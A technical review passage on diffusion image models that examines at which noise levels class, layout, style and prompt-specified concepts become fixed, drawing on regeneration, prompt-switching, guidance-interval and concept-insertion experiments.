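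The better FID is only indirect evidence for the three stages. It shows that the standard loss put too much weight on low noise, but it doesn't show what the network learns in the content stage. They also ran an experiment that makes the evidence harder to interpret, keeping the standard loss but redistributing 250 sampling steps among the three thirds of the schedule. Giving 130 steps to the middle third, which roughly matches the content stage, worsened FID from 10.88 to 12.23. Giving the extra steps to the low-noise third improved it slightly, to 10.62. Samplers evidently still need enough steps at low noise, even though those noise levels deserve less weight in training.

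### Losing the class but keeping the ears

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) ran the most informative version of the test in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*. They noised 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each of 1,000 classes, to various timesteps and regenerated them. Their diffusion model was trained on ImageNet without class labels, so its only information about the original image came from the noisy version.

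Sclocchi and colleagues compared the original and regenerated pictures by feeding both to ConvNeXt, an image classifier. Its early layers respond to simple local features, such as edges and patches of color, and its later layers respond to parts and objects. The final layer gives a score for each class. At every layer, they standardized the activations and computed the cosine similarity between the two pictures' activations, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.

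At low noise, the early layers changed first while the class scores stayed almost the same. The model had altered details such as a leopard's eyes, but the image still showed a leopard. Near t = 500, halfway through the schedule, the similarity of the class scores dropped sharply. The SNR there is about 0.09, in the middle of Choi and colleagues' content stage. The similarity of the early layers instead declined smoothly throughout, and beyond the midpoint these layers matched best. Three versions of ResNet, an older classifier design, gave the same pattern.

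In the example pictures, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and at another noise level it became a butterfly with the leopard's colors and black spots. A dog became a jaguar that kept the dog's ears and paws. A car became a sofa whose armrests were shaped like the car's headlights.

Some small features survive noise levels high enough to change the identity of the object they belong to, so each step toward higher noise does not simply remove the finest remaining detail. Sclocchi and colleagues explicitly disagree with the 2020 claim that only large-scale features survive at high noise.

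The disagreement is partly about terminology, though. "Low-level" here refers to the simple, local features that a classifier detects in its early layers, which aren't necessarily small or high in frequency. A patch of orange fur is low-level, but it can also be part of the broad color pattern that should survive according to the frequency argument. Sclocchi and colleagues compared activations position by position, so a preserved arrangement of colors would also keep the early layers similar. Their curves therefore can't distinguish surviving ears from surviving blobs of color in the same places, and the evidence that ears survive comes from the images themselves.

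Theory also makes it plausible that ears survive. Suppose a spot of 10 by 10 pixels is either light or dark, one unit above or below the midpoint. Its |m|² is 100, so at an SNR of 0.09 the product SNR · |m|² is 9, and an ideal observer identifies the spot correctly 99.9% of the time. The denoiser then has to produce a picture with a dark spot there, which could be an eye, a nose or a butterfly's marking. The sofa suggests the same about layout, since the model kept a shape in its place but did not preserve what the shape was.

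The share of pictures that keep their class may change more gradually than the sharp transition in Sclocchi and colleagues' curve suggests. At each timestep, they plotted the peak of the distribution of similarities, not the average. If some pictures have kept their class and others have lost it, the distribution can have two peaks, and the plotted value jumps to the second peak when it becomes taller than the first.

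*Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) later repeated the test in chains, using each regenerated image as the next starting point, with 20 ImageNet images and 100 rounds per chain. It reports that with little noise per round, activations in the later layers of ConvNeXt stayed similar to those for the original image for longer than activations in the early layers did. With more noise, all layers lost this similarity faster, the differences between them shrank, and their order changed. These findings agree with the single-round result, although 20 images is a small sample.

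### Why a tree of features loses its class suddenly

To explain the crossing curves, Sclocchi and colleagues studied artificial data that grow from a tree. The symbol at the top is the class. A rule expands it into s symbols, as one might expand "leopard" into a head and a body, and further rules expand each of those in turn. After L levels there are s^L symbols at the bottom, which correspond to the visible image. The alphabet has v symbols, and each symbol has m alternative expansions, much as a head can have different kinds of ears. No two symbols share an expansion. Only a fraction f of all possible groups of s symbols is therefore legal, where

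f = m / v^(s−1)

For such data, an algorithm called belief propagation computes the ideal denoiser exactly. It starts with the noisy evidence for each bottom symbol and passes probabilities up the tree to the class, then back down.

Let p be the probability that the algorithm assigns to the correct symbol at one level on the way up. Averaged over random rules, and leaving out a small term for lucky guesses, the probability one level higher is

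p' = p^s / (p^s + f (1 − p^s))

The numerator is the chance that all s symbols in the group are right. The other term in the denominator covers only the fraction f of wrong groups that are legal, because the algorithm can rule out the rest. A small f therefore lets the algorithm correct errors, much as a spelling checker can correct a word because most strings of letters are not words.

Repeating this calculation level by level produces the sudden change. For example, with an alphabet of 32 symbols, 8 expansions per symbol, groups of two and ten levels, f is 0.25. If the evidence gives each bottom symbol a 35% chance of being right, the full equations give the correct class a probability of 97%. At a 25% chance per symbol, that probability falls to 3%, no better than a random guess among 32 classes. The threshold is about 29%, above which each level corrects more errors than it passes on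 instead of letting them accumulate. The change becomes steeper with more levels, and with infinitely many it becomes a phase transition, an abrupt jump at one noise level. The transition requires s · f to be less than about 1. Otherwise even slight noise makes the class of a very deep tree impossible to recover.

The bottom symbols have no such threshold, because each has its own direct evidence, which weakens gradually as noise increases and is not lost by passing through many levels. In the same example, after the algorithm has passed information back down the tree, the average probability of a correct bottom symbol is about 92% in the first case, where the class is nearly certain, and 54% in the second, where the class is a blind guess. The symbols that are recovered correctly can become part of a different class, because many classes use the same symbols.

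The tree also explains why the leopard regenerated from low noise has different eyes but is still a leopard. Each symbol can expand in several ways, so a detail can change into an equivalent one without affecting anything above it in the tree.

Sclocchi and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to classify data from such a tree and compared its activations before and after regeneration. The curves crossed, as they had for ImageNet photographs. They then repeated the experiment with data made of two Gaussian clusters, which most speciation theory assumes. The cluster identity was lost around t = 0.6T, where T is the largest timestep, but every layer of the classifier changed along with it and no curves crossed. A theory of two alternatives can therefore predict when a class is lost, but cannot by itself explain why parts of the old object appear in the new one.

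### Changes that come in blocks

If images have a tree-like structure, a change high in the tree should alter many neighboring parts together. Sclocchi and colleagues tested this in their follow-up, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*. They divided each of 344 ImageNet pictures into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, described each patch with CLIP, and regenerated each picture 128 times per noise level. For every pair of patches, they measured whether large changes in one tended to accompany large changes in the other. They then added up these correlations and divided by the sum of each patch's correlation with itself, which gives a rough count of how many patches change together.

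The count rose with noise, peaked at 0.6 to 0.7 of the way to pure noise, and then fell. Sclocchi and colleagues take the peak to mark the loss of the class. Its position can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of one half, because the two diffusion models have different noise schedules. Results for text were similar. In a language model that hides words instead of adding noise, the changes were most strongly linked when about 60% of the text was hidden, and they extended over seven or eight tokens.

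The peak is hard to explain by frequency alone. As a control, Sclocchi and colleagues did the calculation for random fields that have the same kind of power-law spectrum as photographs but no objects. In these fields, the correlated regions keep growing until the image is pure noise, because each increase in noise erases longer wavelengths. They regard the two accounts as complementary, with frequency describing the pixels and the tree describing objects and their parts.

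Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, takes the image and text results as support for the idea that natural data are compositional. However, the control doesn't quite establish that images have a tree structure. Data with many unrelated classes and no tree could also have a peak, because whole images would change together at the noise level where some regenerations keep the class and others lose it. The combination of growing blocks and crossing curves, which the two-cluster data did not reproduce, is better evidence for a hierarchy.

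## Experiments on when the model uses the prompt

Most of the regeneration tests above used models that take no prompt. A text-to-image model also gets information from the prompt and may use it more at some steps than at others. Researchers have studied this by measuring attention to the prompt, changing or removing the prompt partway through denoising, and limiting guidance to certain noise levels.

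### A prompt that changes partway through

In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) recorded how strongly image positions attended to each token of the prompt. Attention to the text was strong at high noise and weak at low noise, when most attention went to a null token, an extra entry that stands for no text. Self-attention, through which image positions draw on one another, was spread evenly at high noise and followed the picture's content at low noise. Balaji and colleagues concluded that the model first relies on the prompt to form a rough layout and later relies on the image itself, so they trained separate denoisers for different noise ranges.

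They also showed one example of prompt switching, in which a second prompt replaced the first for the last 7%, 30% or 60% of the steps. At 7% the change had no visible effect. At 30% a lemur and its cards became a lion and honey, although the picture showed the influence of both prompts. At 60% the second prompt overrode the first.

The 60% and 30% cases are both hard to reconcile with the idea that the early steps decide everything. In the 60% case, the model used only the first prompt for the earliest 40% of the steps, yet the image followed the second prompt. In the 30% case, the animal could still change after most of the steps were over. But both cases come from one pair of prompts in one model.

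### Removing the prompt for part of generation

Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, removed the prompt instead of replacing it. In one experiment, they ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 steps, withholding the prompt at first and supplying it later. They used CLIP similarity and average pixel difference to compare each picture with the one made using the prompt throughout. Most of the resemblance disappeared when the prompt was missing from the first 20 steps. Having the prompt in the early steps therefore shapes which picture emerges, but a different picture might fit the prompt just as well.

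In the opposite experiment, they supplied the prompt only at the start and used CLIP scores to measure how well the pictures matched it. The prompts were 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the scores for three models, one of them with two samplers.

| Steps with the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM | Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM | PixArt-α, DDIM | PixArt-α, DPM-Solver |
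|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 | 30.7 |
| First 80% | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| First 60% | 30.9 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 30.7 |
| First 40% | 30.5 | 31.1 | 19.6 | 29.4 |
| First 20% | 28.2 | 29.7 | 15.0 | 20.6 |
| None | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 14.9 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first 20% of the steps provide 80% of the total gain in CLIP score from using the prompt. PixArt-α needs the prompt for longer. With the prompt present for the first 40% of the steps, it gets 37% of the gain under DDIM and 92% under DPM-Solver. The network is the same in both cases, so how long the prompt matters depends on the sampler as well as the network.

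In *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of using the prompt only early or only late in generation. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 25 steps and scored the images with FID. Using the prompt at every step gave 22.6, using it for only the first ten steps gave 21.8, and using it for only the remaining steps gave 53.3. They also found that cross-attention maps stop changing much within five to ten steps. They therefore divide generation into a phase of "semantic planning" and a phase of improving fidelity.

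The slight improvement from dropping the prompt is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing the text also turns off classifier-free guidance, because its two predictions become identical, and that alone might improve FID. And FID does not measure whether a picture matches its caption. When Liu and colleagues froze SDXL's cross-attention outputs after step 10, the model's score on DPG-Bench, a test of detailed prompts, fell from 74.9 to 72.4. This was a milder change than removing the text, because the frozen outputs still contained information from the prompt.

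The boundary between their phases also moves. In a 100-step run, withholding the prompt for the first 25 steps raised FID only from 22.2 to 26.4. *Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning* (2025) argues that content emerges gradually, without clear natural boundaries, and at times that vary with the prompt, the resolution and the random seed.

*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method for editing the lettering inside a picture, such as the words on a sign. The method feeds information from a new prompt into a few selected attention layers. Starting this after the first denoising steps, instead of at the beginning, made the lettering more accurate and preserved more of the rest of the picture.

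### Swapping the end of the prompt

Yi and colleagues also tested which part of the prompt acts early. The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion processes the prompt from left to right, so the token that marks the end can hold information about everything before it. Copies of this token also fill the unused places in the prompt. The researchers took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and swapped their end tokens. The pictures tended to match the prompt that supplied the end tokens, although attributes such as color sometimes came from the other prompt's words.

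They then used the foreign end tokens only at the beginning and restored the original ones later. They used CLIP and two models that answer questions about pictures to measure the match. The match with the foreign prompt fell only slightly unless the swap covered just the first few steps. Even though the model received the complete original prompt for the rest of generation, it did not go back to the original object.

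This seems to contradict *eDiff-I*, where a prompt swapped in after 40% of the steps overrode the original. The models and text encoders differ, and Yi and colleagues averaged over many prompts, whereas Balaji and colleagues showed one example. The spacing of the steps may matter even more, as explained below.

### Guidance only in the middle

In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024), Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues kept the prompt or class label at every step but applied guidance only between two noise levels. They give the noise level as σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to an unscaled image, so the SNR is 1/σ².

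On ImageNet pictures 512 pixels wide, the best guidance interval for the largest EDM2 model was σ from 0.19 to 1.61, which covers six of its 32 steps. Limiting guidance to this interval improved FID to 1.40, from 1.81 with guidance at every step. For a diffusion transformer, limiting guidance improved FID from 3.04 to 2.40. Halving or doubling the number of steps in a smaller EDM2 model didn't change the best interval, which suggests that it depends on the noise level and not on the step count. The best interval also depends on the metric, since it was σ from 0.60 to 5.00 for the largest model under a variant of FID that uses features from another network.

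For SDXL, they chose the interval by eye, from σ = 0.28 to 5.42. With their sampler, this leaves the first ten and last six of the 32 steps without guidance. Extending guidance to higher noise simplified the composition and oversaturated the colors, while extending it to lower noise had little visible effect. Inside the interval, stronger guidance sharpened details but left the composition and palette unchanged. This is evidence that palette, a part of style, responds mainly to guidance at high noise.

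However, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect, and never removed the prompt itself. The finding that guidance at the start makes pictures less varied is therefore consistent with the finding that removing the prompt at the start ruins the match with the caption.

Later work still varies guidance over time. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026) replaces hand-chosen intervals with guidance weights learned for each condition and timestep.

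Negative prompts show that the first steps are not always the best time for text to act. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula and steers the picture away from what it names. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied them in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps. Attention for the word "glasses" settled on the woman's head within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but took until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt, apparently because a face had to appear first. Using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps could add glasses to a picture that would otherwise have had none. Negative prompts applied in the middle of generation removed objects and disturbed the layout less.

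### Taking the source image away during an edit

An editing model receives a source image and an instruction, so researchers can remove either one. In *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) tested BAGEL and two sizes of FLUX2-Klein, all of which can both edit images and generate them from text. For part of a 50-step edit, they removed the source image and replaced the instruction with a caption of the desired result, which another AI model had written in advance. The model continued from the same half-finished image in text-to-image mode, then usually returned to editing.

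The experiments tested intervals throughout generation, lasting from 5 steps to 20 or more, as well as switches with no return. Steps 10 to 15, counting from 0, worked well on all three models. On GEdit-Bench, which uses real editing requests, the overall score of the smaller FLUX2-Klein rose from 7.11 to 7.67 out of 10. On GIE-Bench, the share of edits carried out correctly rose from 73.4% to 76.5% for that model, from 77.9% to 81.3% for the larger one, and from 67.2% to 72.4% for BAGEL. Unwanted changes did not increase significantly according to an AI judge, but preservation got worse on a pixel-based measure.

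This switch changes two things at once, so Troeshestova and colleagues also changed each one separately. The next table shows scores from an AI judge for the smaller FLUX2-Klein. The first number in each cell is consistency, which is the lower of two ratings, one for how well the model made the edit and one for how well it preserved everything else. The second number is visual quality. Ordinary editing scored 7.91 and 7.65.

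| Steps changed | Caption instead of instruction, source kept | Source removed, instruction kept | Source removed, caption instead of instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 7.83 / 8.06 | 1.15 / 7.58 | 7.17 / 8.24 |
| 10–19 | 8.13 / 7.79 | 5.21 / 7.81 | 7.88 / 8.05 |
| 20–29 | 8.01 / 7.70 | 7.36 / 7.85 | 8.04 / 7.93 |
| 35–44 | 7.96 / 7.69 | 7.78 / 7.69 | 7.99 / 7.76 |

Removing the source image after the first ten steps accounts for most of the gain in visual quality. The caption then keeps the model from drifting from the scene, which an instruction such as "make the sky darker" barely describes.

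The column with the instruction alone is the most informative about timing. For these edits, supplying the source image late did not make up for its absence at the start. When the source was missing for the first ten steps, consistency fell to 1.15, even though the model then had both the source and the instruction for 40 further steps. Removing the source at steps 35 to 44 lowered consistency by only 0.13 points.

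Switching the model to text-to-image mode for only the last five steps lowered a pixel-based similarity score outside the edited area by 0.005, which was small but statistically significant. Judged preservation did not change significantly.

### Other reasons a late prompt may do nothing

A prompt's weak effect at the end of denoising has several possible explanations, and only one of them is that the content was decided at the beginning.

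Removing the prompt late in generation may have little effect because the prompt has become redundant. Yi and colleagues found that the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt shrinks during generation, which they attribute to the picture already fitting the prompt. A conflicting prompt might still have an effect at the same step. Removal experiments can't detect this, so prompt switching is a better test of whether the content can still change.

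Low attention to the text is also hard to interpret, because a small attention weight can have a large effect. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the token that marks the start of the prompt receives over 90% of the attention, although it contains no information about the prompt. The words and end tokens share the rest, but swapping the end tokens can change the image from a bird to a chair. A shift toward *eDiff-I*'s null token therefore doesn't prove that the text has no effect. Attention to the text isn't always high in the early steps either, since *TSGate* (2026) reports that in diffusion transformers, prompts unlike those used in training receive much less of it.

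Attention still carries some useful information. Troeshestova and colleagues used attention to the source image at step 9 to decide which edits should run without the source for a few steps. On both FLUX2-Klein models, this gave better edits than choosing at random with the same average preservation.

In the two-image example from the theory section, stronger guidance postpones lock-in only slightly. Without guidance, a new prompt that gives m a probability of 1% pulls the clean-image estimate away from m until SNR · |m|² reaches about 2.3. If the model gives m and −m equal probability without a prompt, and the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt is multiplied by 7.5, the value Yi and colleagues used, this limit rises to about 3.6. Beyond that point, both predictions are close to m, so multiplying the difference between them has little effect. The example is only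 a rough guide, and weak guidance might still explain why late prompts are ineffective. A direct test would switch the prompt late and raise the guidance at the same time, which the experiments above did not do.

Finally, too little noise may remain for any prompt to change much. The EDM2 sampler of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues starts at σ = 80 and spaces its steps unevenly. With 7% of the steps left, σ is about 0.009, or 2% of the standard deviation of 0.5 that *eDiff-I* assumes for pixel values. If *eDiff-I* used similar spacing, the failure of a new prompt at that point is very weak evidence of when the lemur became fixed in the image.

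The same spacing could explain why the first prompt had less influence than the second in the other case. After 40% of the steps, σ is still about 5.8, nearly 12 times the standard deviation of the image. SDXL starts generation at σ = 14.6, and its latents have a standard deviation close to 1. The first 40% of *eDiff-I*'s steps may therefore have covered noise levels that SDXL largely skips, and the switch to the second prompt may have come before the model had determined much of the image.

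## Experiments that insert or swap one concept partway through generation

To find out when a particular concept becomes fixed in an image, researchers have changed a single word or phrase of the prompt partway through generation, keeping the starting noise and the rest of the prompt the same. These experiments give the most direct evidence of that timing, because removing the whole prompt shows when the model depends on text but not which properties of the image the text controls at that point.

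### One word in three intervals

Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran Stable Diffusion for 50 steps with the prompt "Two ⟨w⟩ on the street" and changed w twice during the run. In one example, w was "balls" for about the first 6 steps, "pyramids" for the next 10 and "fluffies" for the last 34. The finished picture showed two pyramids with a fluffy texture, in the layout and background that "balls" alone would have produced. Patashnik and colleagues concluded that the three intervals control layout, object shape and fine detail, in that order.

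This evidence consists of example pictures, and the method helps preserve the layout. After the first interval, the researchers used the new word only for the cross-attention values, which determine what a word contributes, and kept the old word for the keys, which mostly determine where it acts. When they used the new word for both, the layout survived less well. In one case, they switched from a bird to a kitten and got two kittens, one where the bird would have been and one where the kitten prompt alone would have put it. Six steps had therefore not fixed the layout firmly enough to survive a complete change of prompt.

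Patashnik and colleagues used the middle interval to change an object's shape. Replacing "basket" with "tray" during only those steps gives a basket of a different shape. When they reshaped the chair in a picture of a dog on a chair, the dog and the background changed too, so the middle steps evidently affect much more than the shape of one object. They had to copy information from the original picture to prevent these other changes.

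The best time to start differs for other swaps. *OMG* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced a generic person with a specific one in SDXL, again with 50 steps. Starting immediately could disturb the layout and light the person and background inconsistently, while starting very late lost the likeness. Starting after about 15 steps worked best. Here too, the method helped preserve the layout by reusing attention maps from the generic picture.

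Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism*, changed the race, gender or age in a person's description partway through generation to make training data in which these attributes are unpredictable. They measured how much the model's predictions under the two descriptions differ at each step, and switched at the step that splits the total difference in half. For faces labelled Black or White, this was t = 640 out of 1,000. A classifier trained on the switched pictures misjudged race in 55% of real photographs, about the same as guessing, compared with 8.5% for one trained on ordinary generated pictures.

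The switched pictures also show that the features making up a broad attribute can become fixed at different times. When the researchers switched the prompt between "man" and "woman" in Stable Diffusion, they got a woman with a mustache and a man in a pink dress. The later prompt changed the person's apparent gender, but some features from the earlier prompt remained.

In *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025) combined two concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by switching prompts partway through 25 denoising steps. In a blend of "lion" and "cat", the first prompt determined the overall shape and the second determined finer features. The best step for the switch depended on the pair, and reversing the order gave different animals. A very late switch sometimes made the picture look like a cartoon and removed fine detail. This suggests that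 the last steps don't just add the new concept's texture to a finished shape, since that should have produced a lion with convincing cat fur.

### Measuring how late a concept can enter

Sammani and colleagues conducted the fullest study of timing, using prompt switching as a measurement. They start generating an image with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", then switch to a concept prompt, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". They repeat the generation with the switch at every possible step. They then use Qwen-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether the person in each finished image is old. Insertion success is the share of random seeds, each giving a different starting noise, for which the answer is yes.

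A base prompt sometimes produces the concept without naming it, as when a landscape prompt produces mountains. Sammani and colleagues therefore discard every seed whose base picture already shows the concept, according to the same judge. If too few seeds remain, they also use the concept as a negative prompt while the base prompt is active. This makes the results easier to interpret but may make insertion harder, because the negative prompt has been steering the picture away from the concept.

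The study covers about 800 concept descriptions, including animals, clothing, actions, materials, weather and artistic styles. Each concept appears in eight contexts. For example, a river might run through a landscape or along a street. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-α and FLUX.1-dev, with 100 seeds per description. They chose 100 because using more made little difference in a trial with 1,000 seeds.

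Time, written as τ = t/1000, falls from 1 to 0 during generation. Two crossing times summarize each curve. τ50 is the smallest τ at which insertion succeeds at least 50% of the time, and τ70 is the same for 70%. Because τ falls, the smallest value marks the latest point at which insertion still reaches that success rate. The following invented curves show how to read these numbers.

| Value of τ at the switch | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
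|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in making the season winter | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Success in adding glasses | 98% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 15% |

For winter, τ50 is 0.7 and τ70 is 0.8. The switch to the new prompt has to happen within the first 30% of generation to work half the time. For glasses, τ50 is 0.4, so the switch can happen 60% of the way through generation and still work half the time, though an early switch works better.

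A crossing time is thus a deadline for adding the glasses to the prompt. It does not show when the model would have drawn them if the prompt had included them from the beginning, or when a probe could first have predicted them.

### Weather before age, and age before accessories

Style, season, weather, time of day and color had the earliest deadlines in all five models. They also had the steepest curves, so a small delay made a large difference. Age and gender came in the middle. Accessories usually had the latest deadlines among human properties, and in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL ethnicity came later than age and gender.

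This order fits the log-odds calculation, since a new season alters snow, leaves, light and sky across most of the picture, while a pair of glasses changes only a small patch. Brushwork could still form late even though style has to be switched early, because a late switch might change the texture without changing the style enough for the judge to answer yes.

Sammani and colleagues give exact average values for accessories in three models. The last column converts τ50 into the share of generation already complete.

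| Model | τ70 | τ50 | Complete at τ50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 54% |
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.41 | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 47% |

In SDXL, which takes 40 steps, delaying the switch by about five steps lowers the success rate for accessories from 70% to 50%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, physical traits have a τ50 of 0.69, a much earlier deadline than that for accessories. The two rectified-flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, have steeper curves and often earlier deadlines than the other models, but the same τ can correspond to different noise levels in different models.

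Some concepts affect each other's timing. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding "female" and "sketch" together moved both deadlines later, while adding a coat and snow together gave nearly the same curves as adding each alone. The deadline for "sketch" can therefore depend on which other concept is added, even within one model.

### How precise the deadlines are

With 100 seeds, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 60%. On an average accessory curve for SDXL, ten percentage points correspond to about 0.06 in τ, or between two and three steps. Small differences between individual curves may therefore be noise. Averages over many concepts and contexts are more reliable, as long as the judge makes no consistent errors.

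Sammani and colleagues compared four judges on six animals in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and got closely matching curves. They report no comparison with human answers, and agreement about animals is weak evidence about harder questions, such as whether a picture looks like autumn. For the abstract concepts "art", "creative" and "elegant", the smallest judge gave consistently lower success rates than the other three.

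If the judge missed concepts that were present, every measured deadline would be too early. For example, if it recognizes a concept in only 90% of the pictures that contain it and never reports it by mistake, a measured success rate of 70% means a true rate of 78%. Small accessories are probably easier to miss than a change of season, so this error should make their deadlines look earlier than they really are. It is therefore unlikely to explain why accessories had the latest deadlines.

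A late switch may also fail because few steps remain. At τ = 0.1, Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 5 of its 50 steps left. Switching at the same noise level but taking more steps afterward would test this. If the switch then succeeded more often, the deadline would partly reflect the sampler's coarse steps; otherwise, the noise level would be the more likely limit. Sammani and colleagues used each model's fixed step schedule throughout, so their curves do not distinguish between these explanations.

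The 50% threshold is a convenient choice, since the success rate falls gradually as the switch happens later. In the invented example, glasses still appear in 15% of pictures after a switch at τ = 0.3, well past their τ50. The deadline would be much earlier for someone who needs an edit to work nearly every time, and could be later for someone willing to try many seeds.

### Unusual combinations have to start earlier

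The latest point in generation at which a concept can be inserted can differ between scenes. In SDXL, a horse had to be inserted into a picture of a living room earlier than a cat did. Sammani and colleagues explain this by how well the concept fits its context, but a horse is also larger than a cat and changes more of the picture, so it should have to be inserted earlier even in a scene where both animals are common.

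Comparisons of the same concept across scenes are more convincing. Medical scrubs had a later deadline in a hospital than on a street, and the reverse was true for a suit. A baby could be inserted later in a playground than at a bus stop, while a teenager showed the opposite pattern. Neither the size of the concept nor a general property of the scene can easily explain these reversals.

The deadlines for unusual combinations may still be misleading, because a model may fail at these combinations even when it has the right prompt from the start. Suppose the full prompt produces scrubs in every hospital picture but in only 75% of street pictures, and delaying the prompt reduces both success rates by the same proportion. The street curve falls to 50% after losing a third of its starting value, while the hospital curve has to lose half, so the street deadline comes earlier. Dividing each curve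 by its value at τ = 1 would remove this difference, but τ50 and τ70 use the raw success rates.

How late a concept can be inserted also depends on the base picture. Style had to be inserted earlier for a bowl of fruit than for a kitchen interior, and insertion success for the fruit had fallen to about zero by τ = 0.5. The average for a category such as style can therefore hide large differences between base pictures.

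### Removing a concept

Sammani and colleagues also ran the switch in reverse, from the concept prompt to the base prompt. They call the result a deletion success score, but it counts the pictures in which the concept remains, so a high score means deletion failed. They show deletion curves for only one prompt pair per concept in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, so the evidence that deletion fails earlier than insertion is more limited than the evidence on insertion.

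They suggest that starting with the concept prompt pushes the image toward the concept in a way that is hard to reverse. The base prompt also still allows the concept, as in the earlier hat example. Switching from night to morning is a fairer test because each prompt rules out the other. Sammani and colleagues note that such pairs behave differently from concepts that are simply present or absent. They chose not to use deletion as a main measure because of these complications.

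A negative prompt directly specifies what to remove from an image. Ban and colleagues varied the step at which a negative prompt began in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 steps in total, and counted how many steps it needed to remove an object. In one example, it needed about ten steps when it began at step 1 but only about four when it began at step 6. The object was gone by around step 10 in both cases, so the first five steps seem to have contributed little. Starting the negative prompt after step 11 did not work.

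The useful period for removing this object was roughly steps 6 to 10. Ban and colleagues then tested negative prompts applied only in steps 5 to 15, on thousands of pictures, with GPT-4V as the judge. Limiting the prompt to these steps kept about 85% of the removal success of a negative prompt used throughout, and the result was closer to the original picture in about 83% of comparisons.

Step 11 of 30 is about 37% of the way through generation, earlier than the average deadline for inserting accessories in the closely related Stable Diffusion 2.1. This suggests that removal can be harder than insertion, even when a prompt explicitly opposes the concept. The comparison is rough because the objects differ and the ordinary prompt, which may itself call for the object, stays in place throughout.

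### Choosing when to edit a picture

If deadlines measure something real, they should help people choose when to make an edit. Sammani and colleagues tested this with 88 pairs of prompts and 20 seeds per pair, giving 1,760 edited images. They averaged the insertion curves for a category, picked the timestep corresponding to a chosen success rate, and switched the prompt there. They compared this approach with two existing editing methods, NTI+P2P and Stable Flow.

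The table shows three scores based on CLIP, and higher is better for all of them. Preservation is the similarity between the edited picture and the original. Prompt match is the similarity between the edited picture and the new prompt. Direction measures how closely the change between the pictures corresponds to the change between the prompts.

| Method | Preservation | Prompt match | Direction |
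|---|---|---|---|
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |
| Switch at 30% success | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Switch at 50% success | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| Switch at 60% success | 0.863 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| Switch at 70% success | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
| Switch at 90% success | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

Sammani and colleagues recommend making the switch at 50% to 70% and describe their method as better than both alternatives on every measure, but this is true only at 50%. At 60% and 70%, the edits are stronger but preserve less of the original than NTI+P2P does.

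Switching early enough for the edit to succeed 90% of the time changes much more than the intended concept, while switching late enough that it succeeds only 30% of the time leaves most of the picture alone. Between these points, preservation of the rest of the picture rises steadily as the switch moves later. If a picture's layout became fixed at a single step, its preservation should jump when the switch moves past that step. The averages show no such jump, although averaging over many pictures could hide it.

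### Prompts whose parts pull in different directions

Choosing when to introduce a concept can also help with scenes that a model rarely saw in training. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, give the example "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday". The model associates howling wolves with the moon, and its earliest clean-image estimates already show a night scene. The finished picture keeps the night and the moon, although the prompt asks for midday.

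Their solution is to begin with a proxy prompt, which describes a more familiar scene with a similar layout. They ask for a dog and a bird at midday, then switch to the wolf and the bat. The scene stays in daylight while the animals change. The proxy needs the right shape and position. When they used a rat as the proxy for the bat, the early layout had no flying animal, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

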